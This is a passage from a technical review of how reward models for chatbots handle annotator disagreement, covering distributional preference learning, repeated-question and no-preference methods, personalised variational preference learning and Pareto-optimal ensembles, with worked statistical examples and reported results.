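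In their other, more direct test, they sorted the model's 32 sampled scores for each response into the five ratings and counted the response as having several peaks if the scores fell into separate groups. They then checked how often this happened at different levels of human disagreement.

| Human ratings of the response | Several peaks, helpfulness | Several peaks, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 38% | 38% |
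| At least 2 points apart | 56% | 55% |
| Both low and high | 63% | 62% |

The model produces several peaks more often when people disagree more, and the pattern is nearly identical for both attributes. It also produces them for more than a third of the responses on which raters roughly agreed. Some of these cases may be real disagreements that a few raters missed, and others may come from the model's sampling settings.

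Out of 100 responses from the dataset, the model would show several peaks for helpfulness in about 45, and the human ratings would be at least 2 points apart for about 24 of those 45. Several peaks therefore raise the chance of substantial disagreement from 43% to 53%. As a way to tell polarised responses from those with little disagreement, the presence of several peaks has an AUROC of about 0.63. This is close to the best results of Zhang and colleagues, although leaving out responses with intermediate disagreement makes the task easier.

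### Predicting how much annotators vary

Researchers who study annotation have asked the simpler question of whether a model can predict from a text how much people's labels for it will vary. Their models aren't reward models, but one of the studies includes HelpSteer2. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) turned each task into a yes-or-no question. If a share p of annotators answer yes, the variance is p(1 − p). They measured the correlation between predicted and actual variance on 1,000 random examples from each dataset.

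They fine-tuned two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on thousands of human labels to predict p. They also prompted much larger models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, to estimate the percentage of annotators who would say yes.

| | HelpSteer2 preferences | Hate speech | Emotions in posts (three tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.53 |
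| Best prompted model | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

Disagreement about chatbot responses was much harder to predict than disagreement about hate speech. The two fine-tuned models learned nothing useful about it, and the best prompted model reached a correlation of only 0.23. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose AUROC of 0.65 for a group that makes up 15% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. The comparison is approximate because the two studies define disagreement differently, but both suggest a weak signal.

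Ni and colleagues also looked at 200 examples per dataset on which annotators were closely divided, with between a third and a half of them in the minority. On HelpSteer2, the fine-tuned models' estimates were off by only 9 to 11 percentage points on average, better than any prompted model. This isn't necessarily a success, because a model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 17 points on these examples, and the near-zero correlations suggest that the fine-tuned models were doing something similar.

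On the same divided examples, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did better than models trained with RLHF in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases from the hate-speech and emotion datasets in which DeepSeek's models of the two types gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable answers reasoned as if everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the RLHF model considered people's different backgrounds. Asking RLHF models to reason step by step usually helped, so the problem seems to be the training, not reasoning itself. The models tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might do better.

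In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) examined which cases models get wrong. They used three datasets of texts that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity on three- or five-point scales. Some of their models predicted the variance of the ratings directly, and others predicted the whole distribution and calculated the variance from it. The two approaches did about equally well, with rank correlations between predicted and actual variance of about 0.3 to 0.45.

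Much of this success may come from predicting the average rating. Zhang and Çöltekin's baseline predicted only the share of annotators who gave a rating above the midpoint. Its correlations were 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29 on the three datasets, while the best of the other models reached 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31. When that share is close to half, the variance is high almost by definition, so a model can rank texts by disagreement fairly well without learning spread separately.

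The predictions also bunched in the middle. Models rated texts with perfect agreement as slightly divisive, and underestimated the variance of the most divisive ones. To study polarisation in particular, Zhang and Çöltekin defined an opposition index:

index = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The index is 1 when half choose the low part and half choose the high part. This happened with a tweet that joked about Donald Trump and fake news on April Fools' Day, which three annotators found inoffensive and three found offensive. For texts with an index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4 on average.

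Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such texts were too rare in training, that some of the disagreement was noise, and that some depended on the annotators' own views, which can't be inferred from the text. With few annotators, a good model should predict less extreme values than those in the data. If low, middle and high ratings are equally likely for a text, its true index is 0.44, but there is a 7% chance that two of four annotators will rate it low and the other two high, giving it an index of 1. A prediction of about 0.4 would be right for that text, but far too low for one that divides people into two camps.

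Zhang and Çöltekin propose using the predictions to decide which texts should go to more annotators. This use depends only on the order of the texts, so the bunching does little harm. The extra ratings would help to distinguish texts on which people really disagree from texts on which the first few annotators disagreed by chance.

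## What can comparisons alone tell us about disagreement?

With unlimited comparisons between every pair of responses, a developer would learn only how often each response beats each of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that these win probabilities are all the preference information in such data, however the votes came about. If two explanations of the votes imply the same win probabilities, no training method can distinguish between them from comparisons alone.

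Comparison data can appear to show disagreement even when no person has judged the responses. Suppose a developer always labels a strong language model's response the winner and a weak model's response the loser. The strong model writes style A 75% of the time and style B 25% of the time, and the weak model does the reverse. When the two styles meet, A wins 90% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fits data of this kind perfectly, with each response's score equal to the logarithm of how much more often it appears as a winner than as a loser (about 1.1 for A and −1.1 for B). B's 10% of wins look like the votes of a dissenting minority, but they come from how often each model writes each style.

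Siththaranjan and colleagues did not determine when DPL recovers the true distribution of utilities. Later work has found several things DPL can't recover from comparisons alone.

### Scores have no fixed origin or unit

The mean-and-variance model's win probabilities depend only on the difference between the two means divided by √(σ_a² + σ_b²). Fang and colleagues prove that two changes to the model leave every such probability the same. Adding a constant to all the means has no effect, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying all the means and all the standard deviations by the same positive number c has no effect either:

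(cμ_a − cμ_b) / √(c²σ_a² + c²σ_b²) = (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)

For example, alternative *a* wins 76% of the time if the means are 1 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5. It also wins 76% of the time if the means are 101 and 100.5 with the same standard deviations, or if the means are 10 and 5 and both standard deviations are 5. A Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the noise, so comparisons leave only the added constant undetermined.

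A standard deviation of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. If a developer flags every response with a σ above 2 and then retrains the model, the new model may settle on a different scale, and the rule will flag a different set. It is safe to use r², or to rank responses by σ or by a low quantile such as μ − 2.33σ, because shifting or rescaling all the distributions doesn't affect these results. Penalizing variance is not safe, because rescaling can change which response scores higher. For example, if one response has a mean of 2 and a σ of 1, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a σ of 0.5, the second scores higher on μ − σ² (1.25 against 1). Halving all four numbers changes no predicted vote, but the first response then scores higher (0.75 against 0.69).

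A similar problem arises when the model describes differences between annotators. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor that depends on facts about the annotator, such as age. The factor is larger for people who choose the better response more reliably. The predicted votes depend only on the product, so a factor of 2 with a score difference of 0.5 gives the same 73% win rate as a factor of 0.5 with a difference of 2. The factor can also be negative, for someone who tends to pick the worse response. Reversing the sign of every factor and every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes whether the annotators are experts or consistently wrong. The paper resolves this by assumption, fixing part of the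 formula for the factor in advance.

### Most responses appear in only one comparison

In RLHF, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. This is why r² can change while the predicted votes stay the same. The multiplier can differ between prompts too. Cattelan describes the same difficulty with two studies of drinks, where researchers can put the paired comparisons on one scale only if the studies share at least one drink. Prompts are like studies that share no drinks. If a developer doubled the means and standard deviations of all responses to medical prompts, the model would fit the votes exactly as well as before, but medical responses would move up the list of the most divisive responses.

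These results hold even with perfect data. In practice, most preference datasets also have only two responses per prompt, so each response appears in a single comparison. The two responses have two means and two standard deviations. Fixing the origin and the unit leaves two unknowns, but there is only one win rate. Adding annotators for that pair would measure the win rate more precisely but still not determine either standard deviation.

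The spread therefore has to come from similar responses to other prompts, and it is only as good as the network's sense of what counts as similar. Developers could reduce this problem by collecting more responses per prompt. PersonalLLM, one of the datasets that Fang and colleagues use, has about eight. Eight responses give 28 win rates for 14 unknowns, which is plenty by Thurstone's way of counting. (The voters in PersonalLLM are ten reward models, though, not people.)

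Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation between learned means and learned spreads on HelpSteer2. They attribute it to the scale's missing origin and unit, but shifting all the means or rescaling everything together doesn't change a correlation coefficient, so the missing origin and unit can't explain it. The shortage of comparisons per response is a likelier cause. It's also possible that people disagree more about responses at one end of the quality scale, in which case some of the correlation is real.

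### Adding two quality bars

Fang and colleagues propose to fix the scale with labels on single responses. The labeller says whether each response is above a low bar and whether it is above a high bar, which amounts to rating it bad, normal or good.

Call the bars t₁ and t₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who put the response above each of them. If people's scores for the response follow a normal distribution,

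q₁ = Φ((μ − t₁)/σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − t₂)/σ)

Let k₁ and k₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

μ − t₁ = σk₁ and μ − t₂ = σk₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes μ, which leaves

σ = (t₂ − t₁)/(k₁ − k₂) and μ = t₁ + σk₁

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and that 60% of people put a response above the low bar and 40% put it above the high one. Then k₁ is 0.253 and k₂ is −0.253, so σ is 1/0.507, or about 1.97, and μ is 0.5. If 98% put a second response above the low bar and only 2% put it above the high one, its μ is also 0.5 but its σ is 0.24. Annotators comparing the two responses would split 50–50, and their votes would not show that the first is far more divisive.

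Without comparisons, we would need two bars to determine the mean and standard deviation. If we knew only that 60% of people put the response above 0, the mean could be 0.253 with a standard deviation of 1, or 2.53 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues train on both kinds of data, adding the loss on the bar labels, weighted by 0.1, to the loss on the votes.

The proof depends heavily on the normal distribution. If the Pell Grant response falls below the low bar for 79% of users, between the bars for 1%, and above the high bar for 20%, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 28 and a mean of about −23, although the bars are only 1 apart. If nobody were in the middle, the formula would divide by zero. So the method fails for the most polarised responses, which are the ones a developer would most want to find. A developer who had the three shares could see the split clearly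 without the formula.

In simulations designed to have normally distributed utilities, the model with bar labels recovered both the true means and the true standard deviations, while the model trained only on votes did not. The model with bar labels kept its advantage when Fang and colleagues randomly changed 40% of those labels.

The experiments on real preference data are less informative about disagreement, because the bar labels didn't come from the annotators. Fang and colleagues scored responses with an outside reward model, Skywork, or with DeepSeek language models that graded each response on six qualities, and put the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The proof requires the share of *people* who put a response above each bar, which a single automatic grader doesn't provide. If the network learned to predict the grader perfectly, the bar labels would push σ towards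 zero even for a response that divides people sharply.

The labels weakened the correlation between mean and spread, but this doesn't show that the spread became a better measure of how much people disagree. Testing that would require bar labels from several people for each response.

### Three explanations of a split vote

So far the question has been how to measure the spread. Saravanan and colleagues ask what the spread consists of. The three explanations of a 50–50 vote mentioned earlier predict different results if annotators get an extra question:

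| What the annotators are like | Share who give the same answer if asked twice | Share who choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random from one occasion to the next | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps have firm and opposite views | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and people toss a coin because the form demands a choice | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous votes can't distinguish these cases, or mixtures of them. The ambiguity is smaller for lopsided votes, but often still large. A 70–30 vote could come from annotators who each pick a 70% of the time, or from 70% who always pick a and 30% who always pick b. It could also come from 40% who always pick a and 60% who have no preference. Only a unanimous vote of the whole population, not just of four people, shows that annotators agree.

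The explanations call for different responses from the developer. The developer should average out noise, but two camps might each want a different answer, and an absence of preference may mean that the prompt needs clarifying. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two explanations produce the same vote shares, any test based only on anonymous votes is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, which is no better than tossing a coin.

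This applies to all distributional models that learn from single anonymous votes. DPL's spread reflects everything in the hidden context, from a firm political view to an accidental click.

### Asking the same annotator twice

To separate stable differences from noise, Saravanan and colleagues asked the same person the same question more than once. Count a vote for a as +1 and a vote for b as −1. Let m be the average answer an annotator would give if asked many times, so m is 1 for someone who always picks a and 0 for someone who picks each half the time. Let M be the average of m over all annotators. Persistent disagreement, D, is the variance of m across annotators.

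An annotator's answers on two occasions, Y₁ and Y₂, each average m. If the two answers are independent for that annotator, their product averages m². Averaging over annotators and subtracting M² gives the variance of m:

D = E[Y₁Y₂] − M² = Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

Suppose 100 annotators split 50–50 on both occasions, with 80 giving the same answer twice and 20 switching. M is 0. The product Y₁Y₂ is 1 for the 80 and −1 for the 20, so its average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and D is also 0.6. D would be 0 if the answers were pure noise and 1 if the annotators formed two camps that never switched.

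An equivalent formula needs no products. It sets D/2 equal to the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the example, different annotators disagree 50% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 20% of the time, so D/2 is 0.3 and D is again 0.6.

D measures how much stable disagreement there is, but not its form. D would be 0.6 both for two equal camps whose members follow their preference 89% of the time and for a population in which 30% always pick a, 30% always pick b, and 40% choose at random. D also doesn't show what the disagreement is about. Annotators who consistently misread the instructions in different ways produce the same D as annotators with different values. Hidden context that changes for the same person, such as the day of the week, counts as noise if the person answers the two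 questions on different days.

The identity also requires the two answers to be independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they said. Suppose everyone chooses at random, except that half of the annotators remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Then 75% give the same answer twice, and D comes out as 0.5 when the true value is 0. Waiting longer before repeating the question would make people less likely to remember their first answer, but it would also give them more time to change their minds.

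The other difficulty is the cost of collecting enough judgments for each pair. With 100 annotators, sampling error alone makes the D of 0.6 uncertain by about 0.16 either way. Many datasets have only four annotators, which makes the estimate for a single pair too noisy to use. The estimate is also biased. A true 50–50 pair will often split 3–1 or 4–0 by chance, which inflates M² and makes D too low by 0.25 on average. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction for the bias, but it doesn't reduce the random error.

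Measuring the average D of a whole dataset takes much less annotation. A developer could have one annotator judge each pair twice and another judge it once. Suppose that across 1,000 pairs, different annotators disagree 35% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 15% of the time. The average D is then 0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Reporting this average alongside r² would be useful, because r² falls with both noise and stable disagreement.

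### Letting annotators decline to choose

A "no preference" button distinguishes people with no preference from people whose preference varies at random, which repeated questions don't do because both groups contradict themselves half the time. The share of people who press the button is the share without a preference, and the difference between the shares who pick a and b is M.

Suppose that in a group similar to the 100 annotators with a D of 0.6, 40% press the button, 30% pick a and 30% pick b. If 40% have no preference, D can't be higher than 0.6, and it reaches 0.6 only if everyone else has a completely firm view. If nobody had pressed the button, the same D would mean that people had leanings but didn't follow them reliably. The button alone wouldn't show whether the other 60% had firm views, because either firm views or random choices could produce a 30% to 30% split.

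A forced choice can hide how many people have no preference. In the survey of universities that Cattelan analyses, the Vienna students could say they had none. Between St. Gallen and Barcelona, 144 chose St. Gallen, 134 chose Barcelona and 25 had no preference. Between Milan and Barcelona, 104 chose Milan, 132 chose Barcelona and 67 had no preference. If the students with no preference were divided equally between the two universities, the first comparison would split 52–48 and the second 45–55. Both would look like close contests, although 22% of students had no preference in the second comparison and 8% in the first.

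Some preference datasets record ties, but developers discard this information. Fang and colleagues count each tie as half a vote for each response, so four ties and a 2–2 split both become 50%. They then drop every pair at exactly 50%, which removes the pairs that divide annotators most evenly along with the pairs where no annotator has a preference.

The theory assumes that people without a preference choose as if tossing a fair coin. Saravanan and colleagues chose this assumption because it makes forced votes as informative as possible. Real annotators may instead choose by habit. If 40% have no preference and all pick the longer response, while the rest split evenly, the total vote is 70–30 for the longer response. The annotators without a preference would also pick it if asked again, so the repeat method would count their habit as a stable view.

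Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated annotators. They built three kinds of pair with the same vote shares. The right response was to average out noise for the first kind, personalise for the second, and ask a further question for the third. With 512 anonymous votes per pair, a rule based on the votes alone sorted the pairs little better than chance. Adding repeats identified the pairs that called for personalisation, and adding the button identified those that called for a question. Only a rule that used both, with up to 64 labels of each kind per pair, reliably sorted all three. Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data. To be 95% sure about one pair whose true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs, it requires about 15,000 repeats and 61,000 ordinary votes, but fewer than 1,000 answers with the button. These are worst-case figures, and the simulation suggests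 that much smaller samples can be enough. Even so, collecting 64 repeats for every pair in a large dataset is impractical, so the method is realistic only for a small sample of pairs or for averages.

### One annotator judges both responses

DPL's formula creates a further problem. To predict a vote, both variants draw scores for a and b separately, as if different people had rated them. In reality, one person judges both in the same hidden context.

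This is why, in the artificial test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a model with exactly the correct distributions would predict a win rate of 62.5% between two alternatives above 0.8, when the true rate is 75%. Training on those votes would move the model away from the correct distributions.

When the same tastes affect both responses, a model that assumes their scores are independent usually learns too small a spread for each. Suppose people disagree a lot about long answers, so that the scores of two long answers each have a standard deviation of 2, but someone who likes one nearly always likes the other, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of only 0.89, which the model can match only by giving each answer a standard deviation of about 0.63. If annotators compared the same answers with short ones, the model would need a larger standard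 deviation. The learned spread therefore depends partly on which responses an answer was compared with.

Thurstone's counting argument, in which four items are enough to find every mean and spread, also relied on zero correlation. If correlations are allowed, there are eight unknowns but only six win rates for four responses, even after fixing everything that can't affect a choice, and adding more responses makes the shortfall larger. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means, spreads and correlations always fit the same win rates. In the simplest case, all the responses have equal means, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the spreads and correlations are.

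Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses recovers much of the information that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a and b are long answers that the same people like, c is a short answer, and all three have the same mean score. Annotators still split 50–50 on every pair. If the three scores were independent and had the same spread, each response would be the favourite of a third of annotators. But if the scores of a and b are almost perfectly correlated, about half of annotators choose c, and the rest are divided between a and b.

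Even then, comparisons cannot reveal disagreement about how good the items are overall. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that adding the same random amount to all of an annotator's scores never changes a choice. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical answers although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. If some annotators think a chatbot should never discuss a certain medical question and others are happy with any careful answer, their votes between two careful answers may look the same.

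Labels on single responses would reveal this difference, but they would also conflict with the votes. Suppose two responses have mean scores of 1 and 0. Annotators differ in general strictness with a standard deviation of 2, and their scores for each response also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Strictness cancels when one person compares the two responses, so the better one wins 92% of the time. Honest answers about the quality bars would include strictness, giving each response a standard deviation of about 2.06. A formula that treats the two scores as independent would then predict a win rate of only 63%. A model that learns from both kinds of label needs a term for what an annotator's scores have in common, which the model of Fang and colleagues lacks.

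## How are the subgroups behind a spread found?

A spread describes a single response, whereas a subgroup is a set of people who consistently differ from other annotators, usually across many responses. Finding a subgroup therefore means learning which judgements go together. The mean-and-variance model can't represent separate groups, and models that can represent two peaks still don't identify which annotators belong to each peak, or whether the same people would split over the next response.

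### Two populations with identical spreads

Suppose that A is a long answer to a tax question and B is a long answer to a cooking question. Annotators compare each of them only with a short answer to the same question, which everyone values at 0.5. Half of the annotators value A at 1 and the other half value it at 0, and B divides them equally. Both of these populations fit the description:

| | Like A and B | Like only A | Like only B | Like neither |
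|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Population 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A and B each win half of their comparisons in both populations, and each has the same distribution of utilities in both. A distributional reward model would therefore learn the same thing from either population. But the difference matters to users. If a chatbot always gave long answers, half of population 1 would like both answers and the other half would like neither, while everyone in population 2 would like one of the two.

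In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) criticize DPL for averaging over the hidden context separately for each item, which loses what they call "persistent annotator identity". They think this matters for robots and other systems that take a sequence of actions, but not for language models, where the risk of one output depends only on that output's own distribution. That is right for a single response, but a chatbot answers the same person many times, so it also matters whether the same people lose out each time.

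The data don't record which votes came from the same annotator. If each annotator judged both pairs, linking their votes would distinguish the two populations, because everyone who chose A would also choose B in population 1, and no one who chose A would choose B in population 2. The developer can link votes with a consistent code for each annotator, without knowing their names.

### Inferring a user's tastes from a few answers

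Variational preference learning (VPL) uses such links. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder network takes several comparisons by the same user and produces a normal distribution over a vector z, which stands for that user's tastes. The reward model then takes a draw of z along with each new response, so its score is r(a, z) instead of r(a). Training maximises

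E[log σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z))] − β · KL(q ‖ N(0, I))

where q is the encoder's distribution for the user and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective with z added. The penalty keeps the encoder from memorising each user. A new user answers between two and eight questions from a fixed survey, and the model needs no retraining.

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real people with known, conflicting tastes, so they simulated users. In their UF-P datasets, each user always picks the response that GPT-4 scored higher on the one quality that user values. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one that values helpfulness and one that values honesty. UF-P-4 adds a type that values instruction-following and a type that values truthfulness. In a simpler dataset called Pets, two types of user agree on the best and worst pet but disagree about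 the two in between.

Kim and Kim (2026) later tested VPL and their own modified version of it on newer language models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both papers include results for DPL. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each method predicted correctly.

| Test | Language model | Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL | Swap-guided version |
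|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, Pets (disputed pairs) | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, UF-P-2 | Llama-2-7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 | – |
| Kim and Kim, Pets | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 100 |
| Kim and Kim, UF-P-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
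| Kim and Kim, UF-P-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

VPL's 25-point lead over DPL on UF-P-2 measures how much a few of the user's earlier answers improve accuracy, not which method models disagreement better. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which both types of user agreed. On every remaining pair, one type chooses what the other rejects. If the two types are equally common, a model with no information about the user, such as DPL, can't do better than 50%, even if it describes the disagreement perfectly.

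Poddar and colleagues also reversed some of those answers at random. VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the answers were reversed. As expected, it fell to the level of the Bradley-Terry model when half were reversed, because the answers then carried no information.

In Kim and Kim's tests, VPL's lead over DPL on the UF-P datasets disappears. The data may be part of the reason. A Bradley-Terry model reaches 62.6% accuracy on their UF-P-2, which would be impossible if two equally common types disagreed on every pair, so their version probably includes pairs on which the types agree. But they also found a fault in VPL, called posterior collapse. The reward model can predict many votes from the text alone. If it ignores z, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by producing the same standard normal distribution for every user. VPL then becomes an ordinary reward model with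 a single score. On UF-P-4, the collapse happened at every penalty strength they tried.

Kim and Kim's remedy starts by inventing an opposite for each user, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of the user's comparisons. When VPL worked, this swap reversed the sign of the mean of z and left its variance unchanged, but when VPL had collapsed, the swap changed neither. They therefore add a loss term that is smallest when the means for a user and the invented opposite point in opposite directions and the variances match. They also let z follow a more flexible distribution than the normal, and let the reward model adjust how much weight it gives to z. The new version didn't collapse in any of their tests.

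Avoiding collapse isn't enough to make z useful. At the penalty strength used in the table, about 91% of the components of VPL's z varied between users on UF-P-2, but accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.5% at a weaker penalty where no component varied. To find out whether the encoder has found real differences between people, a developer should check how much z improves the predictions as well as whether it varies.

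Later papers build on both methods. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from a few survey answers. It uses the swap idea during training, then adjusts each user's z for another 100 steps to fit that user's answers, because a shared encoder may describe some people poorly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each user as a combination of preference patterns that all users share. Its lead over PAL, an earlier personalised method, was largest (1.9%) when each user had supplied only one labelled example.

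These methods place each user at a point in a space of tastes instead of returning a list of subgroups. A subgroup is a cluster of these points. The clusters in Kim and Kim's plots are clear partly because the simulated users come in two or four exact types. Real tastes may vary more gradually, in which case the number of subgroups is partly the developer's choice.

### Looking for groups in anonymous votes

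Many existing datasets have no annotator codes, so several methods try to find the groups without them. Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, searches for a varied set of reward functions that includes a good one for each group. A reward function is Pareto-optimal if no other function satisfies all the votes it satisfies and at least one more. If annotators never make mistakes, the best function for each group is Pareto-optimal.

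To find such functions, POPL uses a procedure called lexicase selection:

1. Start with many random reward functions. For language models, these are variations on the last layer of an existing reward model.
2. Put the votes in a random order.
3. Keep only the functions that rank the first pair as the annotator did, then apply the next vote to those that remain, and so on. If no remaining function satisfies a vote, skip it.
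4. When one function is left, or the votes run out, save a survivor. Repeat with new random orders until there is a full set.
5. Add small random changes to the saved functions and start again from step 2.

When votes conflict, whichever comes first in the random order wins, so different orders favour different points of view. An ordinary reward model would instead produce a compromise between them.

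Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this on the artificial test described earlier, in which hidden context affects only alternatives above 0.8. POPL's set included a function with roughly the right shape for each of the two contexts. POPL can produce its set without group labels, but matching the functions to people requires them. To pick out the two functions, the researchers used a small extra set of votes (2% of the size of the training set) that all came from one context.

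They also compared POPL with DPL on HH-RLHF, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. When each method scored responses by its mean, POPL did clearly better, with a jailbreak rate of 17.6%, compared with 30.5% for the mean-and-variance version of DPL and 32.1% for the categorical version. When they used a low quantile instead, categorical DPL did slightly better, at 13.4%, compared with 15.0% for POPL and 20.3% for mean-and-variance DPL. These results are useful evidence about safety, but they don't show whether POPL's functions correspond to groups of people.

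The two populations from the start of this section show why the functions might not match real subgroups. The votes conflict on both A and B. A function can agree with either group of voters on each question, so there are four possible functions, all Pareto-optimal. Lexicase selection would keep each of them about a quarter of the time. Only two of the four describe anyone in population 1, and the other two describe everyone in population 2. Since the anonymous votes are the same for both populations, POPL cannot determine which two match real voters. Mistaken votes can add further functions that match nobody.

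*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), describes a different method, which looks for a small weighted set of reward functions, called an ensemble, that reproduces the vote shares, without trying to find the true groups. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, functions with 60% of the total weight should rank it higher, a property the researchers call pairwise calibration. For populations 1 and 2, an ensemble of "likes both" and "likes neither" is perfectly calibrated, and so is one of "likes only A" and "likes only B".

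Halpern and colleagues also proved that the ensemble can be small. The number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They therefore build an approximate one step by step. They train a reward model on the soft labels, calculate how far the ensemble's predicted shares are from the real ones, train the next model on those errors, and recalculate all the weights.

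On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single ranking could. But a single ranking is easy to beat because it is treated as predicting that either 0% or 100% of annotators will choose a response. The average majority in MultiPref is 63%, and on a pair with that split, a single ranking has a squared error of at least 0.137. An ensemble that gives equal weight to any reward function and its exact opposite would predict 50% for every pair, and its error on this pair would be 0.017. A harder test would compare the ensembles with the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same soft labels.

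Halpern and colleagues do not insist on groups because, they argue, preferences depend heavily on context, and annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. If so, membership in a fixed group may predict votes well on one topic and badly on another. An ensemble can still offer several different answers, and users can choose among them without anyone knowing which group they belong to.

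*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) combines anonymous votes with a few answers from each new user. Its method, P3L, represents each robot movement as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected movement's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user's answers determine the weight of each direction, and the number of answers can vary, unlike in VPL. In simulated control tasks, P3L predicted new users' preferences more accurately than VPL, which collapsed in some of the larger tasks.

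The anonymous votes contribute less to finding the subgroups than the description suggests. Reversing a vote changes the sign of a difference but not its distance from zero along any direction, so the votes can influence the directions only through the average difference. If two equal groups have opposite preferences, that average is zero. The directions then describe how the movements differ, and almost all the information about preferences comes from the new user's own answers.

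### Choosing the best of three

Asking annotators a different question can reveal more about their preferences while keeping them anonymous. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that each response has known features, such as length or politeness, and that an annotator's reward is θ · ψ, where ψ is the list of features and θ is the annotator's weight on each one. They aim to learn how θ is distributed across the population.

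Suppose half of the annotators have weights θ and the other half have exactly the opposite, −θ. If t is the difference in reward between two responses for the first half, the overall win rate is

½σ(t) + ½σ(−t) = ½

for every possible pair, because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The votes are therefore the same however strongly the camps feel.

Having annotators choose among three responses resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the only feature, ψ, is length, with values of 1, 0 and −1 for long, medium and short responses. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that an annotator with weight θ on length picks a response is proportional to exp(θ · ψ).

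| Annotators | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half have θ = 2, half have θ = −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Half have θ = 4, half have θ = −4 | 49% | 2% | 49% |

Every pairwise vote in all three populations would be split 50–50. But people who feel strongly about length rarely choose the medium response, so its share shows both that there are opposing groups and how strong their preferences are.

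Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that best-of-three choices can reveal correlations between scores. Chidambaram and colleagues use an older theorem from economics to show that, with at least three options and unlimited annotators, one choice from each annotator determines the whole distribution of θ. The theorem requires that the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails, that the features vary in every direction, and that the responses an annotator sees don't depend on the annotator's tastes. Users of a public chatbot write their own prompts, so their data would probably violate the last condition.

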